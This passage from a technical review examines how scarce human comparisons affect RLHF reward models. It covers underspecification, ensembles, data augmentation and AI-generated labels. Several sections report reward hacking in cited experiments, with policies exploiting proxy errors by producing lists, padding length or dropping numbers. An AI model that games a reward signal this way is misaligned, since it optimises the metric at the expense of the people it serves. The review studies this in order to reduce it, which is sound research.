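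This may therefore be a case where a reward model became more accurate with more comparisons but trained a worse policy. But it is only one training run of one reward model, and the same gold model was used to evaluate both the accuracy and the policies. GRPO may also have changed how the reward model scored unfamiliar stories, which a larger dataset alone would not do.

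## Does scarce data harm the policy more than held-out accuracy shows?

Scarce data probably does harm the policy more than held-out accuracy shows when the policy trains for a long time against the reward model, although experiments have not isolated the effect. Training the reward model on fewer comparisons usually lowers its held-out accuracy, and that alone tends to make the policy worse. It is unclear whether two reward models with equal accuracy train equally good policies when one learned from far fewer comparisons. Gao and colleagues hypothesised, on weak evidence, that roughly this equivalence holds for reward models with equal validation loss. The main reason to doubt it is that a small dataset can leave much about the reward undetermined without lowering accuracy on pairs similar to those in the dataset.

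### Many reward models can fit the same comparisons

Suppose a developer has 100 comparisons, each between a correct and a wrong answer to a factual question. Annotators choose the correct answer 75% of the time. The correct answer is the longer one in 95 of the comparisons.

A reward model that scores answers by correctness and one that scores them by length rank those 95 pairs identically. Only the other five pairs distinguish them, and because annotators make mistakes, there is a 10% chance that they chose the longer, wrong answer in most of those five. Held-out pairs from the same source are not much help in telling the two models apart. With unlimited test pairs, the correctness model would score 75% and the length model 72.5%. In a test set of 200 pairs, the models would rank only about ten differently.

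A reward model that scores length and one that scores correctness begin to differ in accuracy once a policy trains against them. A policy rewarded for length learns to write long answers whether or not they are correct. When its right and wrong answers are equally long, the length model ranks them no better than chance, while the correctness model still matches 75% of the labels.

This is underspecification, in which many different reward models fit the same comparisons equally well. More comparisons would help in this example, because about 50 of 1,000 pairs would distinguish length from correctness, and most of those labels would almost certainly favour correctness. But if the correct answer were longer in every pair, no number of similar comparisons would distinguish the two. Scarcity therefore makes underspecification worse but is not its only cause. Real reward models tend to give some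 credit to both length and correctness, and a small dataset only loosely constrains how much credit each gets.

### Equal accuracy, different rankings

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether equally accurate reward models agree on the responses that optimisation produces. They pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies of each size differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per size for each task.

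The 25 largest reward models had similar held-out accuracy, averaging 71.4% on comparisons of summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on comparisons of chatbot responses (standard deviation 0.6 points). Yet in best-of-n sampling, they often gave the highest score to different responses. The table shows how often two of the largest reward models gave the highest score to the same summary.

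| Summaries to choose from | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

Some of this decline is harmless, because a larger set contains more summaries of nearly equal quality. The scores are a better measure of the disagreement's effect. When one of the largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, its own average score rose by 2.21. Reward models with a different pretraining seed scored the same summaries only 1.68 above average, which is 76% of the apparent gain, while those with the same seed gave 89%.

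Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the shift away from the training distribution. Their figures for best-of-n sampling suggest a simpler explanation, because the share was already 76% with only two summaries to choose from and stayed there with up to 64. We would expect a constant share if the scores had a correlation of about 0.76 on all the policy's summaries, whether selected or not. On this reading, the reward models already disagreed before any optimisation, but this wasn't visible in their accuracy figures. Two reward models that are each right 71% of the time could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 58% of pairs, and these disagreed on 22%.

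Reward models disagreed more as reinforcement learning went on. The researchers sampled five summaries per prompt at intervals during training and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell most with a weak KL penalty and between reward models with different pretraining seeds. Part of the fall could have another cause, since a heavily optimised policy may write five summaries so similar that even good judges would rank them differently.

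The results for the trained policies are harder to explain away. The next table shows results for chatbot policies trained against the smallest reward models. A much larger T5 reward model served as the gold model, and each ensemble averaged five scores.

| Reward used in training | Highest gold reward | Gold reward with the weakest KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.43 | −0.35 |
| Five with the same pretraining seed | 1.50 | 0.04 |
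| Five with different pretraining seeds | 1.75 | 1.22 |

Varying the pretraining seed helped much more than varying only the fine-tuning seed, the approach Coste and colleagues had taken. Larger reward models also helped, and even a single reward model of the largest size lost little gold reward under the weakest penalty. In best-of-64 sampling with reward models of that size, the gold model rated the chosen summary above one from the initial policy 85.3% of the time when a single reward model chose it, 87.3% when five with the same pretraining seed did, and 90.0% when five with different pretraining seeds did.

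These figures may overstate how well all the methods perform, because the gold model was trained on the same comparisons as the proxies. With PaLM 2, a separate Google language model, as the judge, the researchers found more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the policy worse.

### What an ensemble can't detect

Ensembles of reward models reduced overoptimisation but did not end it, because their members shared some mistakes. Chatbot policies learned to answer with lists. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the comparisons used lists, but roughly half of the policy's responses did after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the original post, although the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than those they rejected. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency,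 policies wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers.

Policies trained against individual ensemble members developed the same habits. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to disagree on borderline cases but may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction on responses far from the training data. Low disagreement is therefore poor evidence that the comparisons were enough to determine a response's reward.

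The chatbot reward models trained on about 22,000 comparisons, half of a set of 44,000, so underspecification can be serious even with that much data. It would probably be worse with 1,000, but the experiment didn't vary the amount of data, so the results don't show how much worse.

The reward models are also old, but *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) provides newer evidence of the same problem. Ten reward heads on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model were trained on the same comparisons, yet their scores for identical responses differed by more than a constant shift. The heads shared most of their training, so ten fully separate reward models might well differ more.

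### Following the number of comparisons through to the policy

In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) varied the amount of preference data used to train reward models. They built ten reward models from Llama 2 7B. Nine were trained on between 50 and 100,000 comparisons of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and the tenth had no preference training. They also built ten initial policies, ranging from an unmodified Llama 2 to one fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers. They ran PPO on every pairing of reward model and initial policy, then had GPT-4 rate the resulting policies' answers to 1,000 questions.

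Policies generally improved as the reward model became more accurate, but only up to a certain accuracy. The PPO runs in *RewardBench 2* levelled off in a similar way. Above that level, held-out accuracy overstated the benefit of more comparisons, which is nearly the opposite of scarce data doing harm that accuracy fails to show.

The design could have hidden some of the harm. Each PPO run lasted 200 steps with a batch size of 32, or about 6,400 responses if each batch held new ones. In Bai and colleagues' test with two halves of a dataset, the reward models began to diverge only after about 150,000 samples. Short runs leave little time for a policy to exploit the errors of a reward model trained on few comparisons, and they may also explain why the policies stopped improving. The reward models trained on more comparisons apparently also started from initial policies fine-tuned on more examples,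 so the amount of preference data was not the only difference between them.

Lu and colleagues attribute the levelling off to the reward model's errors in judging the policy's own responses. For 1,000 prompts, they sampled answers from the best and fifth-best initial policies and asked people with expertise in computer science which answer was better. Their best reward model agreed with these judgements about 60% of the time (the abstract implies 65%). Its held-out accuracy was evidently 66.1%, though the appendix lists that figure under the wrong heading. When they repeated the test with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, held-out accuracy rose to 67.6%, but agreement on the policies' answers stayed at about 60%.

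With 1,000 judgements, the agreement figure is uncertain by about 3 points either way, so the gap between 66% and 60% is probably real. The reward model may not be at fault, however, because the judges were not the people whose preferences it had learned, and two policies of similar quality may produce answers that anyone would find hard to rank. A further experiment gives better evidence of a fault. When the researchers removed the prompts on which people and the reward model disagreed and trained again, the policy improved significantly.

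The more recent *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) used much more optimisation, though only with best-of-n sampling. It trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model, both with clean labels and with 25% of the labels reversed, using four random seeds each time. It then applied each proxy to 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts.

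The paper reports that reward hacking, meaning a rise in gold reward followed by a fall, was "more apparent" with less data. It suggests that errors may surface early with a large training set, so that gold reward declines as soon as n increases. A proxy that lowers gold reward from the start is worse than one that raises it first, so the remark doesn't establish that less data led to worse responses. In some runs with 20,000 and 80,000 comparisons, gold reward stayed flat or fell and then rose suddenly at large n. The paper compares gold reward across dataset sizes but not at equal accuracy, so it can't establish whether scarce data does more harm than held-out accuracy shows.

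How a dataset is divided between prompts and responses may matter as much as its size. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on up to 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 solutions each, labelled as correct or incorrect. For the same total number of solutions, reward models trained on more questions chose better solutions in best-of-n sampling than those trained on more solutions per question, and the advantage was larger with 64 draws than with four. This suggests that the smallest datasets used by Aouad and colleagues, which covered only a few prompts, were worse than they needed to be. Hou and colleagues also trained policies with PPO, which produced much smaller gains than best-of-n sampling, but they did not vary the reward model's data in those runs.

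Two other recent results concern a shortage of data for training the policy itself. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training reward rose faster for policies trained on a random fifth of the data, but these policies did worse on validation data. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that using a larger share of newly collected training data made the policy worse. Neither result shows what happens when the reward model is trained on fewer comparisons.

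### More comparisons of the same kind

Held-out accuracy can also mislead a developer about what collecting more comparisons would achieve. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on increasingly large samples from four public datasets. They tested each model on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark in *RewardBench 2*.

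Accuracy on data from the same source rose with the amount of training data. The largest average gain was on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, at 2.4 to 4.7 points per doubling. On RewardBench, larger samples often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. In one case, 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF worked better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF, the public dataset from Bai and colleagues.

This fits the case in which the correct answer is longer in every pair. More data from one source makes a reward model better at predicting that source's labels, including any accidental pattern in them, but may not help it judge other responses. If a trained policy's responses are as unfamiliar to the reward model as the benchmark's, a developer with 10,000 comparisons could do almost as well as one with 100,000, despite a clear difference in held-out accuracy. This is an inference, because Shen and colleagues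 didn't train any policies.

They also found that the scores can change greatly without a similarly large change in accuracy. With 30% of the labels reversed, reward models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy, which the researchers describe as fairly robust. But if a reward model's best accuracy is 70%, keeping 79% of it means being right only about 55% of the time.

Even where accuracy held up, the predicted preferences moved towards 50%, so the gaps between scores shrank. Under a KL penalty, halving every gap has the same effect as doubling the penalty coefficient. Two reward models with equal accuracy can therefore move a policy by very different amounts at the same settings. Smaller gaps would keep a policy trained on poor labels closer to the starting model, unless the developer scales the scores back up or weakens the penalty.

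### The error in a small test set

A developer with few comparisons also has few to spare for testing. If a reward model gets 70% of 200 held-out pairs right, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 points, and the 95% interval extends about 6 points either way, from 64% to 76%. The three learning curves from 2020 to 2022 rose by 1.0 to 1.8 points per doubling of the training data, so a gain of 6 points would take between three and six doublings.

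Testing two reward models on the same pairs can reduce this problem, because a hard pair is hard for both, but only if the models usually agree. The largest summary reward models with different pretraining seeds disagree on 22% of pairs. At that rate, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is still about 6.5 points either way. Narrowing it to 1.1 points, the gain from one doubling on the summary curve, would take about 7,000 test pairs.

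Choosing the best of several reward models also introduces a bias. Suppose ten models disagree with each other at that same rate and all have a true accuracy of 70%. On 200 test pairs, the highest score among them would average about 73.6%, so the developer would see an improvement of nearly 4 points that doesn't exist. The same thing happens when choosing among training checkpoints or settings. In this respect, scarce data does make accuracy look better than it is, even before any policy is trained.

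Holding back more pairs for testing is sometimes worthwhile, though it leaves fewer for training. Out of 2,000 comparisons, a test set of 1,000 narrows the interval to about 3 points either way but halves the training data, which would lower accuracy by about 1.1 points on the summary curve. Cross-validation leaves more data for training. The developer splits the comparisons into five parts and trains five reward models, each on four parts, then tests each model on the part it left out. Every comparison is used for testing once, which narrows the interval to roughly 2 points either way, and each model still trains on 1,600 comparisons.

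Some benchmarks for small datasets reserve most of their examples for testing for this reason. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) introduces a test of known biases with 80 training examples and 920 test examples in each of six categories. At 70% accuracy, 920 test pairs give an interval of about 3 points either way. None of these measures helps with underspecification, because even a precise estimate of accuracy on the original source doesn't measure accuracy on other sources.

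### Would on-policy accuracy be enough?

Someone who trusts accuracy can reply that the length example shows only that the developer tested on the wrong pairs. Accuracy on the trained policy's own responses would have dropped to 50% and exposed the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, similarly states that a reward model has to remain reliable on the responses that optimisation steers the policy towards. The reply is correct for the length model, and the disagreement that Lu and colleagues found on their policies' answers supports it.

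*Chasing the Tail* (2025) reports a related experiment, although it concerns training pairs rather than test pairs. One set of response pairs came from the initial policy, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, and another came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. GPT-4.1 compared the responses in each pair. The researchers trained reward models on each set, then used those reward models to train the policy with GRPO. GPT-4.1 also judged the win rates. HealthBench is a separate benchmark of medical conversations.

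| Comparisons used for the reward model | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Between the policy's own responses | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Between Gemini's responses | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

Comparisons between the policy's own responses were more useful than comparisons between better responses. Adding Gemini's pairs raised the win rate but not the HealthBench score, and the researchers suspect that the extra pairs taught the reward model superficial features that GPT-4.1 rates highly. Again, more comparisons seemed to help only by the standards of the judge that had labelled them.

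But on-policy accuracy can also miss a reward model's errors. Suppose a reward model overrates lists. When a policy writes lists 8% of the time, about 15% of random pairs of its responses contain one list and one response in ordinary prose. When it writes lists half the time, half the pairs do, and on-policy accuracy falls. Once it writes only lists, the error raises both scores in every pair and cancels out, so accuracy recovers and a developer who tested only at that point would miss the error.

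The remedy is to collect preference labels that compare the trained policy's responses with those of the initial policy. However, a developer who does this measures the policy's quality directly and has less need for the reward model's accuracy as a substitute. These labels are also scarce. Testing at five points in training with 200 new pairs each would take 1,000 comparisons, and each result would still be uncertain by about 6 percentage points.

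On-policy accuracy also doesn't measure the sizes of the scores. Noam Razin and colleagues showed in 2025 that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy very slowly if its scores barely vary.

Existing results don't show how much of the harm from scarce data would appear in on-policy accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues held the amount of data fixed. Lu and colleagues varied it, but they measured agreement with people only for their best reward models and only on responses from before reinforcement learning. An experiment to settle the question would train reward models on different numbers of comparisons, adjust model size or label quality so that their held-out accuracy matched, and then track gold reward and on-policy accuracy as policies train against each one.

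Much of the data needed to answer this question for best-of-n sampling already exists. The 32 proxies in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* cover four dataset sizes, and the researchers have proxy and gold scores for about 10 million responses. Someone could use those scores to calculate each proxy's accuracy on ordinary pairs and on pairs of high-scoring responses, then check whether the number of training comparisons still predicts gold reward among equally accurate proxies. Answering the question for reinforcement learning would require new training runs much longer than 200 steps.

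## Can other data or training methods replace missing human comparisons?

Other data and better training can make up for some of the missing comparisons. In the clearest case, a reward model pretrained without human labels and then trained on human rankings produced a better policy than one trained only on the same rankings. Many other gains appear only in tests of the reward model, which weakly predict the results of reinforcement learning.

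Some methods make better use of the comparisons a developer already has. They can improve how a reward model generalises, but they can't reveal a preference that is absent from those comparisons. Other methods add information from another source, such as an AI model's judgements, but they also bring in that source's errors.

### Drawing more from each label

A new reward model's output layer starts with random weights. Early in training, errors from this layer also change the rest of the model, which can damage what it learned in pretraining. To address this, Rui Yang and colleagues kept the original layer that predicts text and trained the model to generate text as well as rank responses (*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, 2024). The hidden states, the model's internal representation of a response, must then stay useful for both tasks.

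Yang and colleagues used a training method that raised reward models' accuracy on test sets from other sources, both with 400,000 training comparisons and with 40,000. The resulting reward models also reduced overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling and PPO. The method needs no extra labels, but even the smaller dataset was much larger than the few thousand comparisons that some developers have.

Another approach is to learn how strong each preference is. If people strongly prefer A to C but only slightly prefer A to B, then B is probably better than C, although nobody compared them. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) sorts small groups of comparisons by a sign of strength, such as how many annotators agreed, and trains the reward model to reproduce that order in the gaps between the two responses' scores. The loss comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry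 formula from pairs to rankings. Each ranking ends with an anchor fixed at 0, so the model is also trained to give the preferred response in every pair the higher score.

Suppose all four annotators agreed on one pair, but only three of four agreed on another. If the reward model's score gaps are 1.5 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second, it gives the correct order a probability of

e^1.5 / (e^1.5 + e^0.5 + 1) × e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1) = 0.39

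If the gaps are the other way round, the probability is 0.19. Ordinary training would give both cases the same loss, because it treats each pair separately.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, a public dataset with four annotations for each comparison. Using agreement among annotators as the sign of how strong a preference was raised the score on *RewardBench 2* by 3.0 points, averaged over 30 runs. The method also matched the ordinary reward model's score with about 30% fewer pairs. This saves pairs rather than labels, because measuring agreement takes several labels per pair. A developer who pays for each label might get better results by labeling four times as many pairs once each.

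Signs of preference strength that were easier to collect worked less well. Using annotators' statements of whether a preference was slight or clear added 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. Response times didn't help, perhaps because the annotators were also writing justifications and rating other qualities. The researchers trained policies only in simulated control tasks, such as walking and merging into traffic, with 4,000 training comparisons. The policies were generally better, but the differences were often within the margin of error.

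### Choosing which pairs to label

Developers usually pair responses at random, which wastes labels on pairs with an obvious winner. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) compared several alternatives in a simulation of 100 items with known values. The best method, Swiss InfoGain, works in rounds like a chess tournament and favours pairs whose outcome is hard to predict. It scores each pair as p(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability that the first item wins, so an evenly matched pair scores 0.25 and a pair with a 90% favourite scores 0.09.

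Swiss InfoGain used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. The Bradley–Terry method with random pairs needed more than 17,500 to estimate the items' values better than Swiss InfoGain did, so Swiss InfoGain used about 86% fewer.

The savings are likely to be smaller for a reward model. The 100 items form only 4,950 pairs, so 17,500 random comparisons cover each pair three or four times on average, whereas a reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos also didn't train a neural reward model or a policy. Closely matched pairs may also be the wrong ones to label. In the example with invented citations, the most useful comparisons tested a feature the data barely covered, even though one response was clearly better.

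### Making new pairs from 1,000 old ones

Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, start with 1,000 human comparisons and create more without writing any new text. Their method, LENS, works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent responses inside a language model. It has five steps:

1. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model reads each prompt with each response, and the researchers save its final hidden state as the embedding.
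2. A small network called a variational autoencoder learns to compress each embedding to 16 numbers and reconstruct the original. It represents a response as a cloud of nearby points, so that points close to a real response also decode to plausible embeddings. An extra term in the loss pushes preferred and rejected responses apart.
3. Random noise shifts each compressed response slightly. The method keeps the most likely results and decodes them into new embeddings.
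4. The method pairs preferred embeddings, real or synthetic, with rejected ones.
5. Another small network learns from these pairs to give an embedding a score, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The language model itself doesn't change.

A synthetic pair inherits the label of the original, so the noise must not make the rejected response better than the preferred one. Tao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with high probability,

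new reward gap ≥ original reward gap − c₁σ√d − c₂ε

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, d is the number of compressed dimensions, ε is the reconstruction error, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. In the best setting, σ was 0.1 and d was 16, so σ√d was 0.4. The synthetic label is safe if the original gap is large enough, but this guarantee doesn't cover a pair with almost no gap, like the running routines. The reward in the theorem is the best one that the scoring network could learn from the original kind of data, so if that data has a misleading pattern, the synthetic pairs will repeat it.

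The researchers measured the gain using the gold reward from best-of-16 sampling. The table shows their results after synthesis expanded the original 1,000 pairs eightfold. In the text-based method, a language model wrote new responses and an existing reward model labelled them.

| Training data | Chatbot responses | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human comparisons, small scoring network | 1.43 | 0.78 |
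| Eightfold expansion with new text, full fine-tuning | 1.93 | 1.23 |
| Eightfold expansion with LENS | 2.20 | 1.48 |

The autoencoder matters. Adding noise directly to the embeddings hardly changed the chatbot result (1.46), and drawing new embeddings from a simple bell curve lowered it to 0.94.

Synthetic data still falls well short of real data. On chatbot responses, expanding 100 original comparisons fourfold raised the gold reward from 0.68 to 0.93, while 1,000 real comparisons gave 1.43. LENS also cut the time to create synthetic data from 3.6 hours to 0.2 hours on one GPU, but this saving matters little to a developer who is short of comparisons rather than computing power.

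The gain also carried over to a fine-tuned policy. The researchers used the reward model to choose the best of 16 responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, then trained the language model to imitate the chosen responses. GPT-4 rated the resulting policy above one trained with the text-based method 61% of the time. The test didn't include a policy trained with the original comparisons alone. It also used a single round of imitation, which gives a policy much less opportunity to exploit the reward model than a long run of reinforcement learning does.

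### Making many judgements from one comparison

*GFRIEND* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025) expands a small dataset for a generative reward model. The method has the model judge each comparison several times, with different prompts and random seeds, and explain its reasoning. Judgements that match the human label count as correct. The method then pairs each correct judgement with each incorrect one, so two correct and three incorrect judgements produce six training pairs. It also estimates the model's confidence from the probability the model assigned to its own text, and gives more weight to pairs of confident judgements.

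With 3,000 comparisons, *GFRIEND*'s method scored 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 61.2% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. That gap may be inflated, because the ordinary reward model scored 46.7% and 44.2% on two other test sets, worse than guessing. A better baseline is the original 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, prompted to act as a judge without further training. It scored 65.0% on RewardBench and 62.9% and 66.4% on the other two sets, where *GFRIEND*'s method scored 72.4% and 72.1%.

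The method also did well on a medical dataset with 3,000 training comparisons, scoring 83% against 68% for an ordinary reward model. In a separate test, removing either the sampled judgements or the confidence weights lowered accuracy from 83.9% to about 67%, slightly below the ordinary reward model's 68.5%. Neither part helped without the other, which is an odd result that needs replication.

Zhao and colleagues report accuracy but not the quality of a policy trained with the reward model. This is a serious gap for a reward model that reasons before its verdict, because Raychev and colleagues found that policies were usually rated higher when trained with reward models that gave only an answer, even though those models were less accurate.

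### AI labels guided by human ones

An AI model can label far more pairs than people can, but its labels are most useful when human labels guide them. Liu and colleagues used this approach to curate 26 million training pairs, of which people fully verified fewer than 500,000. In each round, they found human-labelled pairs that the current reward model ranked wrongly and retrieved up to eight similar unlabelled pairs for each. For pairs the model ranked correctly, they retrieved fewer as its confidence rose, with four at 60% confidence and one at 95%. A group of language models labelled the new pairs after seeing similar examples with human labels.

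In a one-round test, filtering the data with AI labels alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples improved on unguided AI labels by 0.9 points. The difference grew over eight rounds, with the full method reaching 83.0, compared with 74.5 without human guidance.

The final stage used no new human labels. It kept or reversed existing labels using two reward models from the earlier stage, one of them trained only on human-verified data. When people checked samples, they agreed with 86% of the labels the method kept and 92% of its reversals. When the method used two older reward models instead, people agreed with 71% and 60%, so about 40% of the reversals would have replaced a correct label with a wrong one.

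Liu and colleagues also trained policies by reinforcement learning. A Llama 3.1 policy with 8 billion parameters averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks after learning from example responses. Training against their new 8-billion-parameter reward model raised this to 40.9, while their older 8-billion-parameter model lowered it to 31.6 and an older one with 27 billion parameters raised it to 34.4. The reward model's improvement therefore carried over to the policy, but the new and older reward models differ in both the amount and the quality of their data. A few hundred thousand human-verified pairs is also not a small dataset, though Liu and colleagues suggest that roughly 100,000 carefully chosen pairs would suffice for this approach.

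### How many human labels a biased AI label is worth

Random mistakes in AI labels average out over a large dataset, but systematic ones don't. For instance, a language model might favor long answers or a particular style, and a reward model trained on its labels will learn the same preference. More labels from the same source make the reward model more confident in the mistake.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a concise answer to a detailed one. An estimate from n human labels has an expected squared error of v/n, where v is at most 0.25. An estimate from unlimited AI labels has no random error but is off by a bias b. The best weighted average of the two has an expected squared error of

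1 / (n/v + 1/b²)

This is the error the developer would get from n + v/b² human labels alone. With v = 0.25 and a bias b of 10 percentage points, any number of AI labels is worth at most 25 human ones. If the bias is 2 points, they are worth up to 625.

The best weight for the AI estimate also falls as human labels accumulate. If the AI estimate has a 10-point bias, its best weight is 20% with 100 human labels and about 2% with 1,000. Methods that reweight mixtures of human and AI labels therefore need some pairs labeled by both humans and AI to estimate the bias.

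The developer can also use those shared pairs to estimate the bias of the AI labels and subtract it, instead of giving the labels less weight. The remaining error depends on how often people and the AI model disagree. If they agree on 80% of pairs, the variance per human label falls from 0.25 to at most 0.20, a modest gain equivalent to having at least 25% more human labels. But a reward model has to estimate much more than one percentage, and an AI model's bias may differ between topics, so a single weight or correction for the whole dataset could still be wrong.

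### Learning from users' reactions

People often reveal what they think of a response when they reply to it. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used these replies to train a reward model without any comparisons, drawing on conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges between people and chatbots. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82% gave no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive.

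The AI model gpt-oss-120b sorted the messages into five levels of satisfaction. The researchers dropped most of the neutral ones, which left 186,000 responses at four levels, from outright rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4). They then trained the reward model to estimate the probability that the feedback on a response exceeds each of the first three levels. The score is one plus the sum of these probabilities, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 give a score of 2.7.

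The 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.0% on RewardBench, while the best ordinary reward model in the comparison scored 95.1%. It scored 69.7% on the hardest part of RM-Bench, a test of whether style misleads a reward model, and none of the ordinary models scored above 62.8%. Peng and colleagues suggest that real users object to long but incorrect answers. With the same amount of data, reward models trained on feedback from ten times as many users were consistently better.

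Reactions can also be misleading. Users often complain when a model rightly refuses a harmful request, which teaches the reward model to penalise correct refusals. The researchers had the AI model look for such cases, and it corrected 572 labels, or about 0.3% of the dataset. Without these corrections, a 4-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on prompts where it should favour a refusal, and rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on harmless prompts, where it should favour a helpful answer. These few systematic errors had made it favour compliance almost regardless of the request.

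Peng and colleagues report that online DPO with their reward model significantly improved a language model's performance in mathematics, instruction following and creative writing. A developer with an existing chatbot could collect this kind of feedback cheaply, but one launching a new product would have to use reactions to other models' responses.

### Pretraining a reward model without preferences

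Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, pretrained reward models to recognise whether two responses came from the same language model. For each prompt, one language model wrote two responses and another wrote one. The reward model learned to score the pair from the same model higher than a pair from different models. The training text needed no human labels and totalled 3.6 trillion tokens, from a pool of 184 language models and training checkpoints.

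This pretraining teaches the reward model, POLAR, how responses differ but not which differences people care about. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on human rankings of three responses to the same prompt. They used the best response as a reference and trained the model to score the second-best as closer to it than the worst. During policy training, POLAR scores each response by comparing it with a reference answer to the same prompt.

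They used PPO to train an 8-billion-parameter InternLM3 policy against several 7-billion-parameter reward models. The policy scores are averages over 20 benchmarks.

| Reward model | Average policy score |
|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 56.5 |
| Human rankings only, no reference answers | 59.7 |
| Human rankings and reference answers | 60.8 |
| Pretraining, human rankings and reference answers | 63.2 |

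All three reward models used the same human data, so the 3.5-point gain over the ordinary reward model is good evidence that other data can partly replace human comparisons. Pretraining accounts for 2.4 of those points, and reference answers for the rest. With a 1.8-billion-parameter reward model, pretraining added 3.2 points. The policy's improvement didn't come simply from seeing good answers, because training it to imitate the reference answers left its average score almost unchanged, at 56.4.

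Reward-model accuracy understated the benefit of the pretraining. Dou and colleagues found that reward models without it were still competitive at predicting human preferences, but the policies trained with them were clearly worse. The two sizes of POLAR also had similar accuracy, but a Llama 3.1 policy averaged 56.3 when trained with the larger one and 52.7 with the smaller.

The method also requires a reference answer for each training prompt, either written by a person or generated by a strong language model, so a developer needs fewer comparisons partly because they supply a different kind of data. Pretraining the larger reward model took 912 GPUs for 175 hours, or about 160,000 GPU-hours, so a developer with few comparisons would realistically have to start from a published reward model of this kind.

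### Updating the reward model as the policy changes

New human comparisons keep a reward model up to date as the policy changes, but collecting them weekly, as Bai and colleagues did, is hard to afford on a small annotation budget.

Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old comparisons. They give more weight to those whose responses the current policy is likely to write, and retrain the reward model without new labels. This improved the final policy on summarisation and chatbot tasks. But reweighting works less well when comparisons are scarce, because a few of them end up with most of the weight. For single responses, the effective number is the original number divided by 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the new policy and the old one. For best-of-16 sampling, 1 + χ² is 8.26, so 4,000 responses count as about 480. For a comparison, both responses have to resemble the new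 policy's, so their weights multiply, and 2,000 comparisons count as about 29 unless the developer makes the weights more even.

R2M, a method from January 2026, updates the reward model with feedback from the policy. It gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, which change during training. This could help the reward model detect changes in the policy, but the hidden states contain no new evidence of what people prefer.

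### Which gains reached a policy

The table lists the methods that create or use data differently, with the main result for each. The results are not comparable across rows because the tests and baselines differ.

| Method | Human comparisons used | Gain on reward-model tests | Gain in the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state regularisation (Yang and colleagues) | 40,000 or 400,000 | Higher accuracy on other sources | Less overoptimisation |
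| Preference strength (Kaufmann and colleagues) | Four labels per pair | 3.0 points on *RewardBench 2* | Control tasks only, often within the margin of error |
| Choosing pairs (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos) | Under 2,500, simulated | Better ranking of 100 simulated items | Not tested |
| Synthetic embeddings (Tao and colleagues) | 1,000 | Measured by gold reward instead | Best-of-16 gold reward rose from 1.43 to 2.20; fine-tuned policy won 61% against text synthesis |
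| Repeated judgements (Zhao and colleagues) | 3,000 | 80.4% on RewardBench, from 65.0% before training | None reported |
| Guided AI labels (Liu and colleagues) | Under 500,000 verified | 83.0 average, against 74.5 without human guidance | 40.9 average, against 34.4 with the best older reward model |
| User reactions (Peng and colleagues) | None | Best result on hard RM-Bench pairs, lower on RewardBench | Improvement with online DPO |
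| Pretraining on policy differences (Dou and colleagues) | A small set of ranked responses | Little of the gain visible in accuracy | 63.2 average, against 60.8 without pretraining |

The result for synthetic embeddings is the most directly relevant to a developer with about 1,000 comparisons, though it comes only from best-of-n sampling and a round of imitation. Pretraining on policy differences has better evidence from reinforcement learning, but it requires reference answers and a very large training run.

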